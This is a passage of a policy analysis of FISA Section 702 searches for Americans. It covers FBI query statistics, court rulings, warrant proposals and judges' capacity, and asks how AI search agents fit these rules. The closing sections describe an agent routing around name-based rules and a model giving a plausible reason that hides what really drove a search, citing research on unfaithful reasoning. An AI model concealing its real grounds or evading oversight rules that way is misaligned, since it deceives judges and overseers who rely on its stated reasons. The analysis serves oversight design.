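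| September 2023 | Staff must write the reason before they search, and a lawyer must approve every batch job |
| April 2024 | RISAA makes these rules law and requires approval of every search for an American |

RISAA also barred the FBI from running searches solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must preserve or hand over in a court case. The law lets a supervisor approve a search for information about an American, although the government's summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, mentions only approval by lawyers.

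The fall in FBI searches for Americans can make the opt-in rule look more effective than it was. The FBI ran 3,171,012 of these searches in the first half of 2021 and 223,041 in the second half, a drop of 93 percent. But almost all of the earlier searches came from several batch jobs by one user, who was looking for possible American victims of a Russian cyber operation against critical infrastructure.

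### Why the FBI searches less

The published totals have fallen sharply since then:

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and NCTC combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

These figures count search terms, not searches. Starting with its 2022 total, the FBI has removed duplicates, so ten searches for one email address count once. An American's email address and phone number still count separately. The 2021 figures are not comparable because they include duplicates. The FBI's totals can also overstate the number of Americans, because the FBI counts all 50 terms in a batch job of 50 if one of them identifies an American. The other agencies' figures cover calendar years, and the NSA counts terms that its lawyers approved, whether or not anyone used them.

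Batch jobs that FBI users reported running with a lawyer's approval also fell, from 51 between March and May 2022 to 5 between September and November 2024. The real drop may have been larger, because smaller jobs did not need approval until September 2023 and the early figures probably omit many of them. In the reporting year that ended in November 2024, the FBI ran 673 queries in 13 approved batch jobs, or about 50 per job.

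Neither the Justice Department nor the FBI has systematically studied why the totals fell. In April 2024, the FISA court took the decline as a sign that FBI searches were intruding less on Americans' privacy. That is a fair conclusion, since even a proper search exposes somebody's messages. It is less clear that the rules mainly stopped improper searches. In the samples the court summarized in 2023 and 2024, fewer than 5 percent of FBI queries failed the standard. The samples came from selected field offices and included searches for foreigners, but if they were roughly typical, most of the 114,000 or so terms that disappeared between 2022 and 2024 would have met the standard.

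A search can meet the standard without producing useful intelligence, so this does not prove that the FBI lost any. But Justice Department officials suspect that some valuable searches have stopped. They told the board's staff that the long form, the written reason and the wait for a lawyer may discourage people from searching, that frequent audits tire them, and that some fear punishment for simple mistakes. ODNI (2026) also partly attributes the lower numbers to "individual caution". Witnesses told the inspector general that the bureau might miss a threat as a result, but they relied mostly on anecdotes.

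FBI staff may also have shifted some of this activity to methods that left no search record. Justice Department lawyers have heard that staff sometimes read through Section 702 messages by hand instead of running a search. Staff could also use the participant filter, which kept no record of its searches until the FBI rebuilt it in 2025. According to the board's staff, the filter dates from 2014, so its existence alone cannot explain a drop that began years later. It could explain part of the drop if agents turned to it as ordinary searches became more trouble, but no one can check this without records of those searches.

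The total rose again in 2025. ODNI called the increase slight, but it was about a third, as Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reported from an FBI letter to Congress. The increase could mean that the rebuilt filter brought hidden searches into the count, but a rise in batch and court-related searches could account for much of it without any change in how agents look for foreign threats. The FBI ran 3,486 queries in batch jobs that year, five times as many as in 2024. It also searched for Americans 1,081 times to meet its duty to preserve or disclose evidence in court cases, up from 113, and it runs most such searches in batches.

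The most plausible reading is that the added steps led FBI staff to give up many lawful searches they considered marginal, along with some improper ones. The 2025 figures fit this reading. The FBI estimated that 3,934 of the terms identified a target or subject of one of its investigations, and it is easy to write a reason for such a search. Another 786 were mainly meant to protect the American they identified. One user had run searches of this kind by the million in 2021.

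The evidence is also recent, and the inspector general's review covered only a year. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) quotes the office's warning that it could not say the problems were "entirely in the past".

### The refused drug certification

The FISA court's yearly review can change the search rules before anyone uses them. In 2024, RISAA added the international trade in illicit drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence. That December, the government asked the court to approve a new certification to collect information about that trade. On February 20, 2025, the court accepted the targeting rules but rejected the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching, keeping and sharing the data.

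The NSA's and CIA's rules did not mention FISA's stricter test for Americans, under which information counts as foreign intelligence only if it is necessary to the country's protection, not just related to it. The government argued that the rules did not need to mention the test because they incorporated the statute's definition, which the staff knew well.

The court had accepted similar rules for the existing certifications, which cover terrorism, weapons proliferation and foreign governments. It treated the drug certification differently because of whose messages the agencies would collect. A target could be a minor figure in the drug trade with no link to a foreign government or terrorist group. Such a person would talk about many other things, and the court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the collected messages would not be foreign intelligence. Some would concern Americans,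 and some would contain evidence of ordinary drug crimes that was useful to a prosecutor but not necessary to national security.

In March the NSA and CIA rewrote their rules to state the necessity test and explain how to apply it. The court approved them on April 9, seven weeks after the refusal. It also required the government to report on staff training, supply quarterly figures on searches for Americans, and submit random samples of queries with the written reasons and the results.

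The refusal was effective partly because the agencies were asking for something new. They could get it only by changing their rules, and a delay interrupted no existing collection. In March 2025 the same judge renewed the older certifications even though the government had not resolved whether the NSA's automatic cross-searches were legal. Refusing to renew them could have disrupted surveillance already under way.

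The required changes were also modest. The court asked for a clearer standard and better guidance, and left the decision about each search with agency staff. In April 2026 the board's staff thought it was too early to judge the effect on privacy.

The case still offers a precedent for search agents. The court held that rules adequate for one collection were inadequate for another, because the same wording would allow more improper searches of the second. It could similarly find that rules written for people who choose their own search terms are inadequate for software that chooses the terms itself. If so, it should require new rules before an agency starts using the software, while the agency still has a reason to accept conditions.

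### Whether one approval could cover a whole run

An agency that wanted to use a search agent under the current rules might treat the agent's queries as a batch job. The board's staff give the example of an analyst who has 50 phone numbers from a terrorist's phone and wants to know whether any of them appear in Section 702 data. Running them together saves time, and one lawyer can check the justification for all of them. FBI guidance still requires every query in the batch to meet the standard on its own. If even two of the numbers fail, the FBI has to treat all 50 queries as improper.

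Lawyers' approval of batch jobs seems to work. Since September 2023, Justice Department reviewers have found only a few improper queries in them, generally because the lawyer and the user had misunderstood each other about what the job would search for. But a lawyer approving a batch job has a list of queries to read. In the chip case, a lawyer could read only queries 1 to 5 and perhaps 12 in advance. Queries 6 to 11 depend on earlier results, so the lawyer could approve only a description, such as "people who helped to ship the chips", without knowing whether it fits Dana Reyes.

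The wording of the standard is another obstacle because it requires "the person conducting the query" to have the factual basis. When the agent searches for Reyes, the analyst has never heard of her. A government lawyer could answer that the analyst has a basis for the whole run, just as an analyst has one reason for searching 50 phone numbers. That answer would conflict with the FBI's guidance on batch jobs. It would also bypass the necessity test, which applies only when a search concerns an American, so a reason for investigating a foreign company cannot satisfy it.

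Errors can also spread further when an agent builds its queries on earlier results. Two bad phone numbers in a batch of 50 do not change what the other 48 retrieve. But if the agent had no proper basis for searching Bellmar Freight in query 6, queries 7 to 11 would also depend on the mistake, because each uses something learned from Bellmar's messages or from a later search they led to.

A single approved rule would work better if it told the agent when to stop. A lawyer could approve the opening queries as a batch. The agent could then follow foreign leads under the general standard if the analyst checked the reason for each one. It would have to stop before using any term that appeared to identify an American, which in the chip case means before query 10. By then there might be a factual basis, since the agent would have found Reyes through the invoice. It could draft a statement citing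 those messages, and a lawyer could decide whether they justified queries 10 and 11.

The agencies' present rules would require this stop at the FBI and, for searches of message content, at the NSA. The CIA and NCTC require a written statement but not a second person's approval, so an agent that could write the statement might continue without stopping. The court could prevent this by requiring a person to read the facts before the search runs. Neither the present rules nor this requirement would stop queries 5, 9 and 12, which name nobody.

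A stopping rule could also send approvers far more requests than they get now. If the Justice Department's suspicions are right, the FBI's totals are low partly because searching for an American takes effort. An AI agent can fill in a long form and write a plausible reason in seconds, and it is not discouraged by audits or career concerns. The rules that discouraged FBI staff from searching might hardly slow it down, and most of the remaining effort would fall on the approvers.

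## The dispute over a court order for each search

At the FBI, a supervisor or a bureau lawyer approves each search for an American in Section 702 data. Many critics of the program want a judge to approve these searches instead. Their constitutional argument depends on whether searching messages that the government has lawfully collected is a new search under the Fourth Amendment. If it is, the government ordinarily needs a warrant; otherwise, Congress can choose whether to require a court order.

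### The Hasbajrami case

In September 2011, the authorities arrested Agron Hasbajrami as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on the way to Pakistan. Hasbajrami, a permanent resident and therefore a US person, pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. The government disclosed only after he was in prison that some of its evidence derived from messages it had collected under Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the trial judge let him withdraw the plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again and kept the right to appeal.

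FBI staff had searched the stored data with Hasbajrami's identifiers and found emails between him and a foreign target. They used those emails to show probable cause for an individual FISA order against him, as Croner (2025) explains in *EDNY Opinion in Hasbajrami Undermines FISA 702*. The judge who approved that order therefore relied on evidence from searches that no judge had approved.

In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the collection. It held that once the government is lawfully collecting a foreigner's email, it does not need a warrant to continue when one of the correspondents turns out to be American. The court was more worried about later searches of the collected email, and thought there were good reasons to treat a query as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that must be reasonable in itself.

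In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that searching stored Section 702 communications is a separate Fourth Amendment event that must itself be reasonable. The court relied partly on *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone even though the police had lawfully seized it. It was also concerned that a huge store of messages that domestic investigators can search at will starts to resemble a general warrant, and that a query lets the government gather information about a particular American whom it could not have targeted, perhaps without any reason to believe that the person has done anything wrong.

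The court distinguished between an FBI agent checking the bureau's own files, which is close to ordinary police work, and an agent searching the much larger collections of other agencies. It did not decide when a query needs a warrant. The record contained too little information about what the FBI had done, so the court sent the case back.

In a ruling made public in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall held that searching Section 702 data for an American's communications presumptively requires a warrant. She was the first federal judge to reach this conclusion. Without a warrant requirement, she reasoned, the government could stockpile Americans' messages and search them "on demand without limitation".

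The government argued that an exception for foreign intelligence applied. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review had recognized one in 2008, with two conditions:

- the surveillance must serve a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement
- a warrant requirement must be very likely to hinder the collection of time-sensitive information

Hall accepted that the searches met the first condition but ruled that they did not meet the second. The FBI had run them over many months, and she found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have frustrated its aims. She added that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied.

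Although the court agreed with Hasbajrami on the law, it did not exclude the evidence. Courts don't exclude evidence when officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, and in 2011 the agents had followed procedures approved by the FISA court.

The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on April 28, 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), which filed a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation supporting the warrant ruling. The court does not appear to have decided the case yet.

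### Judging the program as a whole

In an April 2023 opinion, the FISA court declined to follow the Second Circuit's position. It considers whether the rules for targeting, handling and searching the data are, taken together, reasonable given the government's interest in national security. It therefore treats a query as one stage of a program it has already reviewed. A year later the court again held that searches for Americans do not need a warrant. The think tank CSIS counts four such rulings in *Section 702*.

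Under this approach, the court can still reject bad search rules. In 2018 it held that the FBI's procedures violated the Fourth Amendment because of how staff had used them. But the court judges rules and patterns of use, so a single unjustified search will rarely change its decision.

Several critics of Hall's ruling argue that the government does not need permission to look in its own files. CSIS compares a query to an FBI agent obtaining a suspect's tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service without a warrant. The comparison is weak because taxpayers knowingly send their returns to the government, whereas the cousin in Ohio was writing to a relative.

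Adam Klein, who directs a security law center at the University of Texas, makes a better version of this argument in *Review and Reform* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He points out that the phone in *Riley* belonged to the arrested man, whereas the government created the Section 702 database and controls it. An analyst could lawfully have read any message in the database when it arrived, and may have done so. Klein finds it odd that the sender would later regain a right to privacy in a message that an intelligence officer has already read.

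Hall had rejected this point, comparing it to saying that investigators may read a suspect's letters to a lawyer because the government "filter team" that removes such letters has already seen them. Klein answers that a filter team exists to keep material away from investigators, while the first analyst and the later searcher both want useful intelligence. That reply is fair when both are working on the same threat, but less convincing when an NSA analyst collected the message to learn about an engineer abroad and an FBI agent searches for it to learn about the cousin. The agencies also have hundreds of thousands of targets, so a query may often be the first time anybody looks at a message.

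Croner, a former NSA lawyer, objects that Hall used a framework meant for police work. Hall did not discuss the rule that every query must be reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence, which in Croner's view already prevents indiscriminate searching. The rule does limit what staff may search for, but the agency's own staff decide whether a search meets it, and a warrant is meant to give that decision to a judge.

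If the Second Circuit upholds Hall, the FISA court could keep approving warrantless searches while federal trial judges in three states exclude what those searches found. The ruling would have little effect on people the government never prosecutes. Dana Reyes, the American in the chip example, works in Texas. Even if prosecutors charged her there, the ruling would not bind the trial judge.

Both approaches have a weakness when applied to a search agent. Treating each query as a separate event would require a justification for the two that name Reyes. The FISA court's approach could take account of all twelve, including the three that name nobody, because the court would ask whether the program is still reasonable when software writes the searches. But the court would not examine each query individually.

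### The court-order rule of 2018 to 2024

Congress has required a court order for searches of Section 702 data only once, in its 2017 reauthorization act. The requirement applied to the FBI, and only in full criminal investigations unrelated to national security. An agent in such an investigation could search for an American without an order, but if the search was not for foreign intelligence, the FBI needed a FISA court order based on probable cause before reading the contents of any messages it returned. The act made an exception for threats to life or of serious injury.

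In *Review and Reform*, testimony from the same hearing as Klein's, Goitein (2026) says the FBI never complied with this rule in the six years it was in force. RISAA replaced it in 2024 with the ban on searching solely for evidence of a crime.

Goitein, of the Brennan Center, treats this as part of a long record of broken rules. It is good evidence for that, but it shows little about whether court orders are workable. The FISA court never handled the applications, so nobody learned how long an order would take or how often a judge would refuse.

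Agents could also easily miss the rule, because following it required them to recognize that a search was for an ordinary crime at a time when the FBI's system included Section 702 data in many searches by default. The rule would not have applied in the chip case, because the analyst was looking for foreign intelligence.

### Early searches and probable cause

Klein and Goitein agree that the FBI often searches for Americans early in an investigation, before it has much reason to suspect them. Goitein cites PCLOB's finding that agents routinely do this when they have no factual basis to suspect a crime or a threat. She objects to the practice for this reason, while Klein thinks searching this early is useful because it can reveal a connection that nobody knew about.

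Klein's first example is the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas. The government had collected emails from the gunman, Major Nidal Hasan, to the terrorist cleric Anwar al-Awlaki. In one, Hasan wrote that a suicide bombing that killed innocent people as well as soldiers might be acceptable. A commission later found that investigators should have searched the database to see whether Awlaki had replied. The case shows the value of searching, but no rule requiring a court order prevented the search. Investigators also already had Hasan's emails, which might have persuaded a judge to approve the search.

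Klein's second example, which the FBI revealed in 2024, is stronger because the search itself uncovered the threat. A search for an American showed a link between somebody in the United States and a foreign terrorist group. The suspect had obtained the means for an attack and chosen targets, and the FBI stopped the plot within weeks of the search. Klein does not say what the FBI knew about the person beforehand, so it is hard to tell whether a judge would have approved the search.

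An investigator who needs a search to find out whether someone is dangerous cannot first prove that they are. In Hasbajrami's case, for example, the searches supplied the probable cause for the later order. ODNI says that agencies often search for information about an American as their first step in evaluating a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause.

The objection that waiting for a judge would delay searches is weaker, because an emergency exception would let agents search first and apply afterwards. The phone program had such an exception. It would not help an agent who lacks probable cause, because the judge would still require probable cause a few days later.

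Some of the Americans the FBI searches for are possible victims. Klein cites searches that help the bureau warn people about hacking or espionage, and one that helped disrupt a foreign government's attempt to trick an American into handing over information about weapons of mass destruction. Requiring the FBI to show that a possible victim is a foreign agent would make no sense.

Goitein objects that the government certifies each year that it is not targeting foreigners to reach particular Americans, then searches the collected data for particular Americans. She calls this a "bait and switch" that avoids the individual court order the government would otherwise need. The government answers that it may use lawfully collected information for any legitimate purpose. But Congress required the agencies to minimize the information they keep and use about Americans, and a general permission to use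 it would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

She also points to improper searches for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress. Klein says there is no documented case of intentional abuse in nearly two decades. Both claims can be true, because most recorded violations came from misunderstanding the rules. The difference between abuse and error matters much less to the people searched for than to the staff involved.

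Klein considers the harm modest because the FBI receives only a small share of Section 702 data. This argument does not apply to the NSA or the CIA.

How many valuable searches a court order would prevent depends on what a judge would have to find.

### The proposals

The Congressional Research Service lists three bills from 2026 that would require a warrant to "access U.S. person information" from Section 702: S. 3893, S. 4082 and H.R. 7901. S. 3893 would also narrow the range of companies that must help with surveillance. H.R. 8035 would instead extend Section 702 unchanged. Before the Senate Judiciary Committee, Klein supported an eight-year extension and easier access for Congress to the FISA court's proceedings, but not a court order for searches.

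None of the warrant bills has become law. On June 11, the day before Section 702 lapsed, the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against the extension. One of them, Thomas Massie, told the party's leaders to add a warrant requirement if they wanted Republican votes. The vote is a poor measure of support for a warrant, because most of the opponents were Democrats, many of whom objected mainly to Bill Pulte's appointment. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the civil-society groups that wrote to Congress in November asked for "a warrant or other court order" before agencies search for Americans' private communications.

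A court order can be required before a search or before anyone reads the results, and Congress voted on both versions in April 2024. A House amendment from Representative Andy Biggs would have required a warrant before the search, with exceptions for emergencies, for people who consented, and for searches that used the known technical signatures of cyberattacks. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212. A Senate amendment from Dick Durbin would have let agencies run the search but required an order before anyone read the messages it returned, also with exceptions. It failed by 50 votes to 42.

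The second version resembles the 2018 rule and is less work for investigators. Most searches presumably find nothing and would not need an order. If a search does find messages, the investigator knows they exist before applying for an order.

That knowledge is itself revealing because Section 702 collects only messages to or from foreign targets, so any match for an American's email address shows that the person has been in contact with a target. The second version may also conflict with Hall's ruling that the query is the search, although she treated searches that returned no Section 702 messages as harmless. If the Second Circuit agrees that a query needs a warrant, Congress could add protections but not set a lower standard.

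### The chip search under each rule

A third rule, broader than the two Congress voted on, is also worth testing. Read literally, a requirement for a warrant to "access U.S. person information" could cover any American's message, whatever search returned it. In the chip example, Dana Reyes first appeared in the results of query 8, a search for an invoice number.

| Query | Order before a search for an American | Order before reading what that search returns | Order before reading any American's message |
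|---|---|---|---|
| 8: an invoice number, which leads to Reyes | None | None | Needed for messages to or from an American |
| 10: Reyes's email address | Needed before the search | Needed before reading | Needed before reading |
| 5 and 12: a description in words | None | None | Needed for messages to or from an American |
| 9: emails similar to one already found | None | None | Needed for messages to or from an American |

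Both 2024 versions would affect query 10 and query 11, which names Reyes. Whether the analyst could get an order depends on the kind of probable cause required. Under the standard for individual FISA surveillance, a judge would have to find that Reyes is probably an agent of a foreign power. For an American, that generally means involvement in crimes such as espionage, sabotage or terrorism. An invoice for computer chips would almost certainly not be enough evidence.

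An ordinary criminal warrant instead requires a fair probability that a search will find evidence of a crime. The invoice might meet that standard because it connects Reyes to a suspected breach of the export rules. This could be true even if Bellmar Freight had lied to her about the buyer, since her emails could be evidence against the company. The standard would allow some searches for victims, but it would not help the FBI look for companies that hackers might attack next, because there is often no crime yet.

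The exceptions in the 2024 House amendment would probably not help. Nobody's life is at risk, and an email address is not the signature of a cyberattack. Investigators could ask for Reyes's consent, but asking would warn her if she were an accomplice.

It is harder to predict how the foreign-intelligence exception that Hall considered would apply. The government might argue that waiting for a judge would hinder an AI agent that can finish its work in minutes. But Hall looked at the pace of the investigation, not of the tool. The argument would be strong if the chips were about to leave port, and much weaker if the company had been smuggling them for a year. Some commentators fear that the government could easily find a reason to claim urgency. Congress could address this by writing a narrower exception into the statute.

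A requirement to get an order before reading search results needs an additional rule when a model does the search. A person who sees that Reyes's address has produced fourteen messages can stop before reading them. An agent normally passes the messages straight to the model, which could read them and use them to write query 11. If the law counted only reading by people, the agent could follow up on everything it learned from Reyes's mail without an order. The statute would have to say that giving the messages to a model counts as reading them. The FISA court's 2023 view that software can retrieve and use information before any person sees it would support this rule.

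Neither version would cover query 8, where the American appears only in the results, or the searches that name nobody, where the analyst and the agent may not be interested in any particular person. The third rule would cover them, but software would have to work out, often from only an email address, who is American before anyone could read a message. Analysts would also need an order to read a foreign target's mail as it arrived whenever an American had written part of it, which would end the ordinary use of Section 702. The judges could receive far more applications than they could handle.

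An AI agent can also get around a rule based on names more easily than a person can. Every message from Reyes in the data has a foreign target at the other end. If she wrote to Bellmar's shipping manager, a search for the manager's address would return her emails without a court order. An analyst might have to read hundreds of messages to find hers, which is one reason to search by name, but an AI agent can read them all in a few minutes.

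The rule would work well for a request that starts with an American, such as "What do we have on Dana Reyes?" The searches for donors, journalists and protesters that Goitein cites were of this kind. An agent would have to stop before its first query, and the analyst would have to explain to a judge why Reyes was of interest.

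## How many search requests judges can review, and how well

If every search for an American needed a court order, the FISA court would receive many times more applications than it does now, and some object that its judges could not keep up. Whether they could depends on what counts as one request, which is much harder to settle when a search agent writes the queries.

### The court's present workload

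The court's eleven judges also hear cases in their home districts. They normally take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time, so the court's usual capacity is closer to that of one full-time judge than eleven.

The court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches in 2025, about five a week, according to the Department of Justice (2026). It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. It changed or denied about 39 percent.

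The court looks far more lenient in the department's own count, which covers only final applications. The court approved all 250 that included requests for electronic surveillance, modifying eight. The two counts differ because the government must submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. If the court raises doubts, the government can revise or withdraw the draft, so the problem never appears in a final application. The count of drafts is the better measure of scrutiny, although some modifications may be minor. ODNI also counts three orders on Section 702 that year.

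Many officials work on an application before a judge sees it. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), an FBI agent sets out the facts, and supervisors and lawyers in the field office and at headquarters approve the request. A Justice Department lawyer then drafts the application, the FBI's director or deputy director certifies it, and the Attorney General or another senior official approves it. Klein calls this process "laborious" and thinks it is appropriate when an American is secretly accused of working for a foreign power.

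If the FBI had followed the same steps for each of the 7,413 US-person terms it searched in 2025, its top two officials would have had to certify about 28 applications every working day. They would probably have fallen behind before the judges did, so a court order for searches would need a shorter application.

FISA's emergency procedure would not reduce the judges' work, because a judge still has to read an application afterward. The Attorney General can approve urgent surveillance immediately, but must notify a judge at the time and file the application within seven days.

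### Counting the judge-hours

The time that judges need is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. If *R* is the number of requests and *m* is the minutes per request, then

$$\text{judge-hours}=\frac{R\times m}{60}$$

The table is based on an assumed 30 minutes of a judge's time per request and 1,800 working hours per judge each year. It covers the FBI's totals for 2025 and 2022, and a hypothetical year in which the FBI asks a search agent 7,413 questions and each question produces 200 queries.

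| What a judge must approve | Requests | Judge-hours | Judge-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each US-person term, at the 2025 level | 7,413 | 3,707 | 2 |
| Each US-person term, at the 2022 level | 119,383 | 59,692 | 33 |
| Each query an agent writes, at 200 per question | 1,482,600 | 741,300 | 412 |

The first case would take judges about 71 hours a week, which is too much for one duty judge but not for two or three. Adding the other agencies' 7,724 terms would bring the total to about four judge-years. The number of requests might well be lower, because one application could cover both a person's email address and phone number, or a whole batch job. Congress enlarged the court from seven judges to eleven in 2001 and could enlarge it again. The objection that judges lack the time is therefore weak at present volumes.

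It is stronger at the 2022 number of FBI searches, which would take all eleven judges three years of full-time work to review. But the FBI ran those searches under looser rules, and requiring a court order would discourage many such searches.

In the third case, judges could not handle the workload. It would occupy more than half of the federal district judgeships in the United States, which had fewer than 700 in 2025. The assumption of 200 queries per question is high, since agents in published tests often made about a dozen, but even 12 queries per question would take 25 judge-years. A judge would also need 100 hours to review the 200 queries from a single question, so the analyst would lose the benefit of the agent's speed.

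If the judge approves the analyst's question instead, the total falls back to two judge-years, however many queries the agent writes. But the judge then knows much less about what the order allows. In the chip example, a judge who approved the question about Kestrin Devices would have made no decision about Dana Reyes.

A judge could also approve the question and then each American whom the agent wants to search for. Each American would take another half hour, so for 7,413 questions, this would add about two judge-years for every American that the average question leads to. If the average question led to one American, as in the chip example, the court would need about four judge-years, including the time spent on the questions. If it led to ten, the court would need more than 20. Nobody has published this average for intercepted messages, but an agency could measure it in a trial before Congress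 settled on a rule.

The number of questions would probably also rise above 7,413, because an analyst who can get an answer in minutes has reason to ask more often.

### How Utah judges review warrants

Judges may spend less than thirty minutes on each request. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines 33,465 warrant applications that police officers in Utah filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. Nearly 120 judges reviewed them. Utah's system records when a judge opens an application and when they decide, so the researchers could measure how long each review took.

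The median review took 3 minutes 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93 percent of applications on first submission and 98 percent in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew. They took a median of 2 minutes 50 seconds to approve an application and 6 minutes 54 seconds to deny one. The researchers think that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong.

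Judges did not spend noticeably more time on longer applications; the correlation between length and review time was only 0.069. The researchers compared word counts with reading speeds and estimated that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the applications they approved. The result held when the researchers left out drunk-driving cases, which tend to be nearly identical, and when they removed standard text.

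They also read some of the applications themselves. One judge took 46 seconds to approve an application with nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts, in which officers asked to enter at night without knocking. Another judge approved a search of "a rose gold iPhone" in 39 seconds. The warrant did not say whose phone it was, so on its face it covered any rose gold iPhone. The researchers thought this error was probably harmless in practice, though it made the warrant unconstitutionally broad.

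Some judges were also 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve an application than their colleagues in the same district. Utah police officers told the researchers that they often held an application until a more favorable judge came on duty.

The Utah Judiciary disputes the study. In KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), it says that it told the researchers about errors in their data almost a year before publication. Its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. This conflicts with the study less than it seems to, because the study emphasizes the median, and a few very long reviews can raise an average a great deal without changing the median much. The study's own average was about nine minutes after the researchers removed 17 extreme cases. The average could therefore be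 around ten minutes even if half of all reviews take three minutes or less.

A short review can be adequate because probable cause is a low standard, officers learn what judges will accept, and experienced judges know where to look in an application. The researchers admit that they do not know how long a review should take or how many applications deserved approval. They also could not read the denied applications, because the state had not kept them. Their evidence shows that many reviews were too quick to catch a subtle problem, but not how many searches should never have happened.

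The FISA court seems to review requests more closely than Utah judges do. It changed or refused 39 percent of drafts in 2025, while Utah judges denied about 6 percent of first submissions. The gap is large, although the figures aren't equivalent because the FISA court's includes modifications. A likely reason is that the court gets about five applications a week and has a week to review each draft. Utah judges on warrant duty also handle arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, sometimes late at night. If the FISA court received more than 140 search requests a week, its reviews might become more like Utah's.

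At three minutes per request, reviewing every query in the 200-query case would take 41 judge-years instead of 412. That would still far exceed the court's capacity, and most of the reviews would be too short to catch much.

Requiring judges to spend a minimum time on each request might not help, because a judge could open a request and leave it on the screen. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest having a second judge randomly check a colleague's decisions instead. They also recommend showing judges their own review times. The judges they spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

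### What an application leaves out

A careful judge can still approve a bad application, because only the government supplies the facts. The best-known example is the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, Horowitz (2019), then the Justice Department's inspector general, told a Senate committee that the first of four applications contained seven significant errors or omissions, and that there were 17 by the last renewal.

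The applications relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, to support the claim that Page was coordinating with the Russian government. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source and learned things that raised serious doubts about the reports. FBI staff did not tell the Justice Department, and the three renewal applications left the information out. All four applications also omitted that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told it about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers.

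The judges could not have found these facts by spending more time reading the applications. Horowitz found no evidence that the agents who helped prepare them had intentionally misled the court, but he did not accept the agents' explanations. He did not speculate about whether the court would have refused an accurate application.

The inspector general's office then checked whether the problem was more widespread. In 2001, after the FISA court complained about errors in 75 applications, the FBI adopted a verification process called the Woods Procedures. It requires the case agent to keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement in an application, and a supervisor to review the file.

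The office examined 29 applications that the court approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, and found that the FBI had not followed the procedure in any of them. The Justice Department later told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications, four of which it considered material. In another 209 instances, the file lacked support for a statement, though the FBI later found it elsewhere. At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications between January 2015 and March 2020 had a missing or incomplete file.

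Most of these errors probably did not affect a judge's decision, although the department that filed the applications also judged how serious the errors were. The procedure itself has a more important weakness, which is that a file of supporting documents can show that a statement is true but can't show what the application wrongly left out. The most damaging failures in the Page case were omissions.

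Congress tightened the rules in 2024. According to Klein, all factual statements must be sworn, a designated lawyer must examine every application to monitor an American, and renewals must go back to the judge who approved the original order. The designated lawyer could help with omissions by asking what is missing, but would also depend on the government for the answer unless the government had to open its files.

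In the chip example, suppose the agent had found a message in which Bellmar Freight's manager joked about lying to Reyes. An application that cited the invoice but left out the joke would make Reyes look like an accomplice. A judge who spent an extra hour reading the application would still not learn about the message.

One advantage of a search agent over a human investigator is that the software can keep a copy of every message the agent retrieved. An application could include the full set, and someone could check it for facts that weigh against a warrant. Few investigators could reconstruct everything they had read before applying.

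### Reasons written by a model

One argument against letting AI systems write search requests is that they cannot explain their decisions. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* describes a tradeoff in which more accurate models make decisions that are harder to justify in advance, but it also says the common description of these models as "black boxes" is exaggerated.

The tradeoff matters less for a warrant than it first appears, because a judge needs to know which facts support a suspicion, not how a police officer's brain produced it. Before searching for Reyes, the agent could cite the invoice with her name on it, and a judge could read the invoice without knowing anything about the model. Neither the agent nor a human investigator could have named her at the start.

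The tradeoff is a real obstacle when the model's judgment is the only evidence. If an agent requests a search for someone because their messages resemble a smuggler's in some way it can't specify, the judge has no facts to weigh and should refuse the request, however accurate the model usually is.

A harder problem is that a language model can always produce a reason for a search. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. The models often followed the hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. Those models are now old, and answering test questions is very different from applying for a search, but the result shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer.

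Suppose the agent picked an American chip distributor because it remembered the company's name from an old smuggling case. It could then find an unrelated invoice and present that as the reason. The request would look well supported, and the judge would have no sign that the agent chose the company before finding the invoice.

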